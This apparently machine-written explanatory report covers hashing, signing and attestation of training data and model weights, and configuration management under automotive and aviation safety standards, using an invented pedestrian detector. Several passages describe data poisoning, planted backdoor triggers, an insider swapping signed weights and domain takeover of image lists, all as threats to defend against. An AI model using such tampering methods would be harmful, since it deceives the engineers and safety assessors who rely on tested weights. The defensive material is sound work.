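# Cryptographic signing, hashing and attestation of datasets and model weights

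## What hashes, signatures and attestations show, and what a safety case needs

Cryptographic hashing, digital signing and attestation are ways to check that a file is the one it is supposed to be and to record who vouched for it. Software makers have long used them to protect programs on their way to users. Engineers now also apply them to training datasets and to model weights, the numbers that a model learns from the data and that determine how it behaves. The stakes are highest in products that can kill people when they fail, such as cars and aircraft. Makers of these products have to argue from evidence that they are safe, and that evidence concerns a particular set of weights trained on a particular dataset.

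In this invented example, a carmaker builds a pedestrian detector for a car's front camera and trains it on 2 million images, about 1 terabyte (TB) of data. The detector has 25 million weights. They take up 100 megabytes (MB) at 32 bits each, and 25 MB after the carmaker reduces them to 8 bits each for the small computer in the car.

### Hashes and checksums

A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length value, called a hash or digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, a very common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The tutorial *secure hash algorithms* gives a digest beginning 2cf24dba for "hello" and one beginning 185f8db3 for "Hello". The digest of the detector's 100 MB of weights is also 64 digits long, and flipping one bit of one weight would in practice produce a very different digest.

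The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves hash functions for government use, and NIST's *Hash Functions* lists three properties that an approved function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a random digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest.
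- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs that share a digest.

Second-preimage and collision attacks differ in how much freedom the attacker has. An outsider who wants to replace the carmaker's released weights needs a second preimage, a different file that matches the existing digest. An insider who prepares both files, a clean one for the tests and a doctored one for the cars, needs only a collision, which is much easier to find. NIST puts SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions, meaning about 2^128 attempts, and at 256 bits against preimages. For second preimages, it subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file from 256. The 100 MB file has about 1.6 million blocks, so this subtracts about 21 bits and leaves about 235.

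The figure of 128 comes from the birthday bound. Among *k* different files there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2^256 of sharing a digest. The chance of at least one match is therefore roughly *k*²/2^257 while it is small, and it reaches one half when *k* is about 1.18 × 2^128. A machine that computed a billion billion digests a second would need more than ten trillion years to compute that many. Accidental matches are not worth worrying about either, since the chance that any two different images among the carmaker's 2 million share a digest is below 2 in 10^65.

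All of this assumes that no shortcut exists. Cryptographers look for shortcuts by attacking versions of SHA-256 with fewer than its full 64 steps. According to *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (2026), collision attacks reached at most 31 steps for more than a decade, then advanced quickly in 2026 to a practical collision at 36 steps and theoretical attacks at 38 and 39. The 38-step attack would still take about 2^104 operations, and the paper describes the full function's security margin as substantial. The older SHA-1 has no such margin, and NIST has disallowed it for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

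Makers of embedded systems often use a check that takes less computation, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC). It treats the file as one long polynomial with coefficients of 0 and 1, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder, which is usually 32 bits long. A 32-bit CRC detects every burst of errors up to 32 bits long and misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. It works very well against cable noise or a failing memory cell but is useless against deliberate tampering, because the calculation is linear. Anyone who alters the weights can use simple algebra to find values for four bytes elsewhere in the file that restore the old remainder. Those four bytes take up only one 32-bit weight out of 25 million. A longer CRC is also linear and would fail in the same way.

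A hash protects against that trick only if the person checking has the right digest to compare with. Anyone who can replace the weights can also replace a digest stored in a text file next to them.

### Naming data by its hash

Under content addressing, a system uses the hash of a file or dataset as its name, so the name identifies specific bytes, whereas the content at an ordinary web address can change. People distribute some datasets as lists of web addresses. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, recount a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker who takes over an expired domain name on such a list can serve any images they like to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. If the list had included a digest for each image, downloaders could have detected and discarded the substitutes.

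For large collections a single digest over everything is clumsy. On an ordinary processor, Gan and Ghodsi report, hashing the language model GPT2-XL, with its 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. At that pace, assuming 32-bit weights, one pass over the carmaker's terabyte would take more than an hour, and changing one image would mean starting again. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. Suppose the carmaker splits the dataset into four parts, A, B, C and D. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end, it computes:

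```
hA = H(A)    hB = H(B)    hC = H(C)    hD = H(D)
hAB = H(hA ‖ hB)          hCD = H(hC ‖ hD)
root = H(hAB ‖ hCD)
```

The root stands for the whole dataset. Suppose an auditor has the root from a trustworthy source and wants to know whether part C belongs to the dataset. The carmaker sends C and two digests, hD and hAB. The auditor hashes C to get hC, joins it with hD and hashes the pair to get hCD, then joins hAB with hCD and hashes again. If the result equals the root, C was in the dataset at that position, byte for byte, and the auditor has confirmed this without needing A, B or D. To pass off an altered C, the carmaker would have to find two inputs with the same digest somewhere along the path.

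The proof grows very slowly with the number of leaves. If each of the 2 million images is its own leaf, the tree has 21 levels, so a membership proof is 21 digests, or 672 bytes. Processors can hash leaves in parallel, and Gan and Ghodsi note that after a change to one image, only the path from that image to the root needs rehashing. Practical designs also mark leaves and inner nodes differently before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as data.

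### Signatures, certificates and attestations

The auditor still needs a root they can trust, and a digital signature provides one. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one shared with everyone else. To sign the weights, the carmaker computes their digest and combines it with the private key to produce a short signature. The person checking recomputes the digest from the file they received and uses the public key to test it against the signature.

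A successful signature check shows that someone holding the private key signed these bytes, but not who signed them (the key may have been stolen), when they signed, or whether they had looked at the file.

A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named company, person or machine between two dates. The authority's own key may have a certificate from another authority, and the chain ends at a root that the person checking has already decided to trust. A valid chain shows that the authority tied this key to this name for this period, but not that the key's owner still has sole control of it. One way to make misuse easier to spot is to record each signature in a public append-only record called a transparency log, as the signing framework Sigstore does.

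As of December 2026, it is less certain than it was a few months earlier that signatures are hard to forge. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they named no algorithms. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, the newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many of today's signatures rely on, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, because the agency's list of algorithms to look for includes those curves but not RSA, an older method. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's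 earlier guidance already preferred RSA and a larger curve, so the list might look the same even if there were no new attack.

Hurst seems right that the public wording is not enough to settle this. The two still agree on what to do, and Hurst explains that it matters for products because someone who could forge signatures on a weakened curve could sign a software update without waiting for a quantum computer. The list covers key exchange, signatures and certificates, so it gives no reason to doubt SHA-256. NIST (2026) remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

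An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact, meaning here a dataset, a weights file or anything else that the work produces. In the format that Gan and Ghodsi adopt, the innermost layer names the artifact and gives its digest, the next wraps that statement together with a signature, and the outermost adds the certificates or public key needed for checking. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, sorts the possible claims into three kinds. For the pedestrian detector they might run as follows:

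- Integrity: the model has this digest.
- Provenance, the record of how something came to be: the carmaker produced the model by running this training program on the dataset with this root hash.
- Property: the model finds 98% of the pedestrians in this set of test images.

Each claim in CoSAI's scheme ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A successful check shows that A made this claim about the artifact with this digest, and that nobody has altered the claim since. The 98% figure could still be wrong, through a mistake or a lie. CoSAI leaves consumers to decide whose claims to accept, and to trust A less if one turns out false. That rule is reasonable for people choosing among models to download, but less reassuring when the claim concerns a car that is already on the road.

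### From the camera to the car

The carmaker's data and weights pass through many hands and machines, and the bytes can change at every stage.

| Stage | What exists | How the bytes could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Camera images from test cars | A failing disk damages them, or someone swaps files during upload |
| Labelling | Images plus boxes drawn around pedestrians | A contractor's tool re-compresses images; a person moves or deletes boxes |
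| Storage | The dataset, 1 TB | Anyone with write access adds, removes or replaces images |
| Training | Images decoded, cropped and shuffled in memory | The preparation code alters pixels after any check of the stored files |
| Release | 100 MB of 32-bit weights | An insider swaps the file before anyone signs it |
| Distribution | The same file on a model hub, a server that stores and hands out models | An attacker breaks into the hub or the connection |
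| Conversion | 25 MB of 8-bit weights, compiled for the car's chip | The conversion changes the whole file, on purpose |
| Installation | The converted file in the car | Someone tampers with the update, or a memory fault flips a bit |

A valid signature covers only the period between signing and checking. CoSAI therefore wants producers to sign as early as possible, ideally when training ends, since a malicious insider could alter a model between training and publication. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. CoSAI also recommends checking the signature just before the weights are loaded from disk into memory. A signature on the released weights does not cover the labelling contractor's earlier work or the converted file used in the car. Conversion produces a different file with a different digest, so someone has to vouch for that file separately.

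### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the detector, the main claim might be that the car detects pedestrians in time to brake on city streets, by day and in rain, at up to 50 km/h. That claim depends on narrower ones: that the training images cover the people, weather and streets the car will encounter; that the labels are correct; that the detector misses fewer pedestrians than an agreed limit on images not used in training; and that other parts of the car compensate when it does miss one.

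The evidence for these is mostly testing and analysis, and cryptography adds almost nothing to it. But every test result also assumes that the weights in the car are the ones the engineers tested, and this assumption is easy to leave unwritten. If they are not the same weights, the test report describes a different detector. Hashes and signatures are useful for checking this assumption and the parallel one, that the dataset the engineers reviewed is the one they trained on.

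Artifact integrity means that bytes have not changed since a stated moment. In safety standards, "safety integrity" means the rigour required of a function, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 grades from level A to level D according to the danger if the function fails. A system can have one without the other. If hardly any of the 2 million images show a person in a wheelchair, the detector may miss wheelchair users, and every car that receives an intact copy of the weights will have the same fault. A flipped bit in the last place of one weight changes the digest but probably makes no difference to the detector's output. CoSAI supports signing but accepts that a signature does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

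People hold four views on how much effort these tools deserve, and what kind. The first is that datasets and weights are part of the design, so engineers should control their configuration by identifying them exactly, freezing approved versions and requiring a formal decision for any change. The second is that the files should be signed, as software makers sign programs, so that whoever loads a model can check its origin and refuse an altered copy. The third group wants proof of how the files were made. They think a signature on the finished weights comes too late, and want signed records of the data, code and steps that produced them. The fourth group, the sceptics, warns against mistaking integrity for safety, because a flawed model can have a valid signature.

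## The case for treating datasets and weights as configuration items

Many safety engineers would recognise the carmaker's problem, because factories could install the wrong version of a program long before cars had neural networks. The usual defence is configuration management, the formal control of versions and changes. According to NASA's Software Engineering Handbook, the aim is to ensure that a project uses only authorized and validated versions of what it produces.

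A safety engineer needs to know which of two weights files the engineers approved, why the files differ and which tests to repeat. A digest can show only that they differ, but configuration management supplies the rest. It also catches honest mistakes, such as a build script that picks up last month's weights, and a safety engineer would expect far more of these than acts of sabotage. Car and aircraft makers already have the procedures and staff for configuration management.

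### Versions and calibration data in ISO 26262

Part 8 of ISO 26262, on supporting processes, covers configuration management and change management. They are in clauses 7 and 8 of the first edition, ISO (2011). The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), still covers both, and ISO has listed it for revision. Under configuration management, engineers control versions throughout the product's life. Under change management, they must analyse the effects of a proposed change before anyone makes it, to keep the car safe.

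Part 6, on software, has rules for calibration data, which look a lot like weights. Calibration data are numbers that engineers tune for a particular vehicle without rewriting the program, such as an engine's idle speed. In Annex C, ISO (2018) requires the carmaker to specify the valid values, purpose, range and units of these numbers, and any known dependencies between them (C.4.6). The data take the highest integrity level of any software safety requirement they could violate (C.4.7). Before release, engineers must verify that the numbers meet their specification and that the software does its safety-related job with them in place (C.4.9).

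The carmaker must also be able to detect unintended changes to safety-related calibration data (C.4.10). ISO highly recommends plausibility checks at every level from A to D. It recommends duplicate storage and error-detecting codes at levels A to C, and highly recommends both at level D. The carmaker can choose a suitable combination but must justify it. Like a CRC, these measures catch accidental damage but are not reliable protection against deliberate tampering.

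### The configuration process in DO-178C

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. The configuration management objectives are the same from A to D. Section 7 of DO-178C, *Software Configuration Management Process*, divides the work as follows:

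- Identification (7.2.1): developers label every configuration item, meaning anything they control as a unit, before anyone uses it or refers to it.
- Baselines (7.2.2): they keep approved sets of items in a controlled library and protect them from change. Each new baseline has to be traceable to the one it came from.
- Problem reports (7.2.3): they describe each defect, name the items it affects and record the correction.
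- Change control and review (7.2.4 and 7.2.5): any change to an item gives it a new identity. Developers assess what the change does to the system's requirements and safety, then repeat their work from the point where the change affects its results.
- Status accounting (7.2.6): they report the current state of items, baselines and problem reports.
- Archiving, retrieval and release (7.2.7): they protect stored data from unauthorized changes, decay and disaster, and release items formally before manufacture.

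The Software Configuration Index (11.16) defines the product's baseline by listing the versions that make up the approved software. A companion index (11.15) identifies the tools.

Developers must apply the whole process only to items in Control Category 1. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* explains that for items in Control Category 2, developers can skip formal problem reporting, change review and release, but must still identify, trace and retain the items and protect them from unauthorized changes. Compilers and other build tools belong at least in Category 2 (7.5), and by analogy so would the tool that reduces the detector's weights to 8 bits. The process continues for as long as the product is in service and extends to suppliers, which for the pedestrian detector would include the labelling contractor.

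In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) examined which DO-178C objectives a neural network could meet. They found that configuration management does not depend on the technology, and that developers could meet all of its objectives for machine-learning data with traditional methods, at any level, although large datasets might need special attention.

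*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes a system that recognises airport signs. Git, the usual version-control program, can perform badly on large collections of images, so the team added DVC, which stores the images on a separate server while Git tracks a small text file that refers to them. Their compliance analysis left out configuration management on the grounds that machine learning does not much affect it. The claim that the old process suffices is therefore based more on a reading of the standard than on testing the process.

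*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes one case involving a regulator. Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. After Collins had documented its training data, tools and parameter choices, the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed with the company on how to show compliance within the existing framework. The network performed a level D function and the pilot could ignore its advice, so the case is weak evidence about a detector that brakes a car.

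### A baseline for the pedestrian detector

The carmaker works under ISO 26262 but can borrow the more detailed steps of DO-178C. Suppose it names its approved set of items PD-4.0. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) proposes version control for the data, annotations, training logs, software dependencies, architecture, hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose before training), weights, deployment configuration and test metrics. The carmaker's list is similar but also includes random seeds.

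| Item | What PD-4.0 fixes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Every image, with its place, time and weather | Nobody can tell which conditions the detector learned from |
| Labels | Every box, and the instructions to the labellers | A later correction erases what the detector learned from |
| Splits | 2 million images for training, 50,000 for tuning, 100,000 for the final test | Test images slip into training and flatter the results |
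| Code | The preparation, training and evaluation programs | A repeat run may crop or scale the images differently |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | Layers, learning rate, batch size, stopping rule | Nobody can repeat the training |
| Random seeds | The numbers that determine the starting weights and the order of the images | A repeat run starts from different weights |
| Libraries and hardware | Exact versions and processor types | Rounding differences change the result |
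| Released weights | The 100 MB file and its training log | The test results belong to no particular file |
| Conversion | The tool, its settings and the 25 MB file | Nothing links the car's file to the released one |
| Test results | The report, the agreed limit and the versions tested | Nobody can tell which detector passed |

The splits need their own rule. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) includes one in its example of a camera system for aerial refuelling, where each image must belong to exactly one dataset. The carmaker should go further and keep all the images from one drive in the same split, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical.

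### One corrected label

A year after release, an engineer notices a test image in which the contractor drew no box around a child behind a parked van. Adding the box to the archived dataset would take ten seconds and slightly improve it, but the archive would no longer contain the version used for the test report, and nobody could reproduce the reported figures.

The engineer instead files a problem report, naming the label file and its version, with the change control board, a group of engineers and managers who approve, defer or reject changes. The board wants to know how far the problem extends. In PD-4.0 the test images contained 100,000 labelled pedestrians, of whom the detector missed 2,000, or 2%. One more missed child does not visibly change that rate. But when the carmaker checks the rest of the contractor's work, it finds 500 unlabelled pedestrians in the test images, most of them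 half hidden, and the detector misses 400 of them. This raises the miss rate to 2,400 out of 100,500, or about 2.4%, which is above the agreed limit of 2.2%.

The weights have not changed, and any signature on them is still valid. But the safety case has lost one of its main pieces of evidence, and the carmaker learned this from an ordinary problem report.

The board tells the people responsible for the car's safety assessment, who have to decide what to do about cars already on the road. The contractor left out boxes in the training images too, so the carmaker corrects both sets of labels and trains again. Even with the same seeds, almost all of the 25 million weights come out different. The engineers have to convert the new weights and repeat every test. With ordinary software they could often retest only the functions a change affected, but nobody can identify which part of a network a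 few hundred labels affected.

The result is PD-4.1, with a recorded link to PD-4.0. The old baseline stays in the archive because cars still run it and someone may have to investigate an accident. The problem report closes once it lists the versions that resolve the problem. If the engineer had found only a single bad label in a training image, the board could reasonably have put off the correction until the next training run.

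### Weights as parameter data

Dmitriev and colleagues decided against treating weights as Parameter Data Items, a DO-178C category that might seem to fit them. AFuzion's *PDI's* explains that these items are configurable elements outside the executable program that alter how airborne software behaves. Developers have to show that the parameter file is correct and complete, and that they have verified it (objectives 8 and 9 in Table A-5). As Dmitriev and colleagues read section 6.6, developers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. That is practical for a small table of settings, but they consider it impossible for a large network.

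The calibration rules in ISO 26262 have the same problem. An engineer can specify that an idle speed between 600 and 900 revolutions per minute is valid, and a colleague can check that range, but nobody can do this for one weight among millions. The chip maker Renesas describes a shortcut for configurable software, which is to verify the software over a range of admissible settings and then show that a customer's settings fall within it. This does not work for weights, because a file in which every weight is zero would pass almost any range check, yet the detector would detect nothing.

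Dmitriev and colleagues instead treat the trained network as part of the design, in place of what DO-178C calls low-level requirements. This is legitimate, but it works only because level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so it does not matter that no requirement traces to an individual weight. At level C those objectives apply, and the runway sign system needed two different networks, trained on separate datasets, with a monitor that suppresses the output when they disagree. Of the 23 objectives in that analysis, 5 depend on this arrangement, including the one on tracing the network to its requirements.

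The safety engineer's view still seems tenable. Configuration management needs a unit that people can name, freeze and test, and the whole weights file is one. The drawback is that any change to the file means testing everything again.

### An insider who can rewrite the archive

A harder case for the view is an administrator who replaces the weights in PD-4.0 with a doctored file, keeps the name and version number, and edits the log. DO-178C calls for procedures in both control categories that prevent unauthorized changes (7.2.7.b.1), but section 7 doesn't specify the method. If the carmaker relies on access rights, they won't stop the administrator, who already has them. NASA recommends audits to catch mismatches between an item and its records, but an auditor who compares version numbers will find that they match. DO-178C also calls for duplicate copies in physically separate archives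 in case of disaster. Comparing the copies could expose the swap if the administrator could not reach both.

Sabotage is probably much less common than mix-ups, but it still matters. An insider can do it, as an intern did to ByteDance's models, and one doctored file could end up in every car.

It is better to make hashes and signatures part of configuration management. The carmaker adds a SHA-256 digest to every line of the configuration index, and the head of quality assurance, who has no write access to the archive, signs the index. The doctored file would then no longer match the index. Some archives already record digests. A US Department of Transportation library's catalogue entry for *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) includes a SHA-512 digest of the document. Anyone who can edit a catalogue can also replace the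 digests in it, so the carmaker's signature has to come from a person outside the archive.

This answer is convincing as long as the digest in the index matches the file the engineers tested. If the administrator swaps the weights after the tests but before anyone computes the digest, quality assurance will sign for the doctored file. The test bench should therefore compute the digest of the file it loads and print it in the test report, so that the head of quality assurance can compare the two digests before signing.

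## What ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and European aviation guidance require of training data

ISO 26262 and DO-178C contain nothing specific about training data. Standards bodies and the European aviation regulator have spent several years filling that gap, and the resulting documents adopt much of the configuration view. Under them, engineers should know where their data came from, protect it from unnoticed changes and freeze the versions they use.

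A rule on training data can require a specific method, such as a SHA-256 digest for every file, or only a result, such as uncorrupted data. A developer might meet the second kind of rule with a CRC, which would catch errors from a failing disk but not an insider swapping images.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it covers the pedestrian detector. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that ISO can issue before it has agreed a full international standard. Carmakers follow ISO/PAS 8800 voluntarily unless a customer or regulator requires it.

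ISO sells the full text, and the free preview gives the contents list without the requirements. Clause 11, "Data-related considerations", takes up 16 pages and is built around a reference dataset lifecycle, in which engineers specify, build and test a dataset much as they would a program. For the pedestrian detector, the steps might run as follows:

- Safety analysis (11.4.3): the engineers work out how the data could lead the detector to miss someone, and notice that hardly any images show wheelchair users.
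- Requirements (11.4.4): they set a minimum number of such images, by day and by night.
- Design (11.4.5): they decide which cities, cameras and seasons will supply the images.
- Implementation (11.4.6): they collect, label and prepare them.
- Verification (11.4.7): they check the dataset against its requirements.
- Validation (11.4.8): they check that a dataset meeting those requirements is good enough for the real road.
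- Maintenance (11.4.9): they correct and extend it after release.

The safety analysis takes up about six pages, more than any other step. Its place near the start makes sense, because engineers can't write useful data requirements until they know which gaps in the data would be dangerous.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example from the British standards body BSI, shows where such requirements come from. It starts with the number of stop signs a self-driving car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers use the number of signs the car is likely to pass to work out how often it may miss any single sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they also work out how many of those frames the detector has to get right. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs correctly in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Another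 requirement is that the detector locate each sign to within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These figures mean that the dataset needs signs photographed from 80 metres away as well as from close up, and labels that record positions much more precisely than 1.2 metres. Hawkins also reports that every refined safety requirement has to trace back to a requirement from the wider vehicle, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. These links between engineering decisions show why the dataset contains distant stop signs, but not whether the files on the disk are the ones the engineers reviewed. The example assumes that engineers deal elsewhere with hardware failures and with systematic faults in the computer that runs the model.

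In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025, revised April 2026), Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm turn the dataset properties of ISO/PAS 8800 into measurable requirements, and link each safety requirement to dataset measurements and test evidence. Specifications for driving data typically specify a minimum number of different traffic lights or signs, or the distance to drive in each country and in each type of weather and light. The paper opens by calling "dataset integrity" fundamental to safety, but its introduction is mostly about coverage, diversity and label quality, and a dataset could fail on all of these even if no one had altered it.

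Abbaspour and colleagues also describe a "data flywheel", in which developers find a model's mistakes on the road, relabel the images concerned, retrain the model and release the new version. Each cycle produces a new dataset and new weights, so someone has to approve a new baseline.

None of the headings in ISO's preview mentions hashes or signatures. The specification appears to rely on the older ISO 26262 for configuration control, since clause 6.1 applies that standard to AI systems and Hawkins lists compliance with it as a requirement for hardware faults and classic systematic faults. Judging by the public material, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the result but doesn't prescribe how to achieve it.

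Automotive SPICE, a model that carmakers use to assess how their suppliers develop software, has similar wording. Eclipse S-CORE's *SUP.11 Machine Learning Data Management* reproduces the relevant process, whose purpose includes maintaining "the integrity and quality of the ML data". The listed outcomes include a data management system and checks against quality criteria, but they again specify no particular mechanism.

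### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, with a third edition published in 2023. It covers vehicles that drive themselves without human supervision, so it would apply to the pedestrian detector only if the carmaker put it in a driverless car. Like ISO/PAS 8800, it is voluntary.

The standard is organised around the safety case. It lists many topics that the developer has to address, including training data, development tools and bought-in components. For the detector, the developer would have to argue that the training and test images are adequate, that the labelling and conversion tools do not introduce dangerous errors, and that any network bought from a supplier is fit for its new use. An assessor independent of the developer then judges the argument.

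UL 4600 prescribes no particular technology for this. A digest could identify the version of the purchased network that the supplier tested, and a signature could show who supplied it, but the developer decides whether to use either. Much therefore depends on the assessor's judgment. One assessor may accept "we control access to the archive" as a sufficient argument, while another may not.

### EASA's objectives for data

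The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published much more detail. Its 283-page Concept Paper Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. The paper is not law, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. But the objectives matter to anyone seeking approval because EASA can apply them to a single project through special conditions and Certification Review Items, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain.

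Most objectives come with an "anticipated" means of compliance, which is EASA's suggestion for how to meet them. The following bear most directly on hashes and signatures:

- DA-04, data quality requirements: the applicant specifies what the data must satisfy. This includes the ability to determine their origin, traceability through the whole pipeline, and the mechanisms that prevent corruption during storage, processing or transmission.
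- DM-07, data verification: the applicant checks the data against those requirements. EASA's suggested means (DM-07-4) calls for an unambiguous trace from each dataset to its source data, including intermediate versions, and for every operation to be reproducible.
- CM-01, configuration management: the applicant applies the usual principles to everything the work produces. The collected data, the training, validation and test sets for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data become configuration items.
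- IS-01 to IS-03, information security: the applicant identifies threats, chooses countermeasures and checks that they work. One of the threats is poisoning, in which an attacker alters data to change the model's behaviour.
- ORG-02, organisation: the company keeps assessing these risks during design, production and operation.

None of these objectives mentions a hash or a digital signature. DA-04 comes closest, because the applicant must specify a mechanism, but any suitable one will do. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) makes the broader point that EASA tells developers which objectives to meet but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them.

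EASA took its list for DA-04 partly from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), ED-76A already covers traceability and an "assurance level", the degree of confidence that nothing has corrupted the data.

EASA's objectives don't bind a carmaker, but the pedestrian detector can illustrate them. A test car records a frame, the contractor's labelling tool re-compresses it, and the carmaker's preparation program crops it for training. An auditor then picks one cropped image and asks where it came from. Under DM-07-4, the carmaker should be able to produce the re-compressed image and the original frame, then repeat both operations and get the same result. The repeat may fail if the contractor has updated its tool and kept no copy of the old version, which is a good reason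 for CM-01 to count tools as configuration items.

The carmaker could do all this without cryptography by keeping a trusted second copy of every version and comparing the files bit by bit, but digests need much less storage. Three SHA-256 digests for each of 2 million images come to 192 MB, and anyone with a trustworthy copy of that list can check a single file without a second copy of the dataset. The carmaker still has to keep the original images and the tools, because it cannot recreate an image from its digest.

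Digests also help a little in checking that the datasets are independent. EASA's suggested means for safety-related applications (DM-07-5) allows no data point in the test set to appear in the training or validation sets. Comparing digests would expose exact copies, but not near-identical frames recorded during the same drive.

If the carmaker buys images from another company, EASA's notes would let it treat a later stage, such as delivery, as the origin, as long as it explains how the data were handled before then. A digest computed at delivery lets the carmaker detect any later change to the images, but it has to rely on the supplier's account of what happened earlier.

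### Accidental corruption and deliberate tampering

EASA deals with deliberate changes to data separately from other corruption. A note under DA-04 refers to the provisions for organisations, where ORG-02 covers "data set poisoning". EASA says no commonly recognised protection has proved effective in every case, and refers applicants to a 2021 report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

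EASA gives STRIP as an example of a check against poisoning. STRIP blends an input with other images and looks for predictions that stay suspiciously constant. Because it examines how the trained model behaves, it might reveal a hidden trigger that an attacker planted before the carmaker computed any digests. The carmaker would want to use hashes as well, because although they cannot reveal such a trigger, they can reveal a single altered label that has no visible effect on the model.

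Because of this separation, a company could meet DA-04 with a CRC on every file and answer the poisoning threat with access rights. Neither measure would detect an administrator who edits the labels and recomputes the CRCs. A careful assessor should object under IS-03, which calls for evidence that the countermeasures work, but the wording of DA-04 does not require anyone to consider this attack.

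Two binding EU regulations, 2022/1645 and 2023/203, back the security provisions by requiring approved aviation organisations to manage information-security risks that could affect safety. The first took effect in October 2025 and the second in 2026. EASA expects compliance to include managing data poisoning during development, but again leaves the choice of protection open.

### NPA 2025-07 and the delayed ED-324

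On 10 November 2025, EASA took the first step towards turning its guidance into regulation by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft for comment. It contains detailed specifications with acceptable means of compliance and guidance, as the title in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) shows. In its summary, EASA describes the draft as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include data governance (Article 10) and, where appropriate, measures to prevent and detect manipulation of training data (Article 15), though the Act does not specify which measures.

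The proposal reworks the concept paper. EASA's slides on it compare earlier objectives with the wording of the Act and mark some to keep and others to move. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team at the flight-training company CAE describes the new requirements as high-level and independent of any technology, so they are unlikely to name a hash function. EASA (2026) gives some idea of what will remain in a paper prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It includes configuration control and controls on data collection, labelling and quality in AI assurance, and suggests that regulators ask applicants how they protected their datasets.

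The proposal was still pending in September 2026. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* had reported a three-month consultation and a second NPA, due in 2026, that would add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as moving toward such domain-specific requirements. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. Issue 03 adds further AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

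Applicants who want more detailed methods have been waiting for ED-324, which the American standards body SAE calls ARP6983. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write standards for AI in aviation. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date of the first public version. By August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 ballot comments, and SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. That date has also passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which gives the group's next meeting as 7 December 2026, lists ED-324 as a draft with a new target of 31 December.

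The public accounts of the draft cover requirements in more detail than files. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* describes a process in which engineers start with the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then derive the conditions for the machine-learning part and then the dataset. They develop a model to meet the requirements and describe it precisely enough for others to implement on the aircraft's hardware. As with the stop signs, this process would explain why the dataset looks as it does, but would not show whether someone has changed it since.

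The slides by SAE and EUROCAE mention requirements for data quality but put information security outside the scope of the first issue. A separate report on security is still a draft. Signatures mainly defend against deliberate tampering, so the first issue seems unlikely to require them. The first issue would also exclude the most critical functions, levels A and B, for which EASA does not yet accept machine learning either.

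### What the rules leave open

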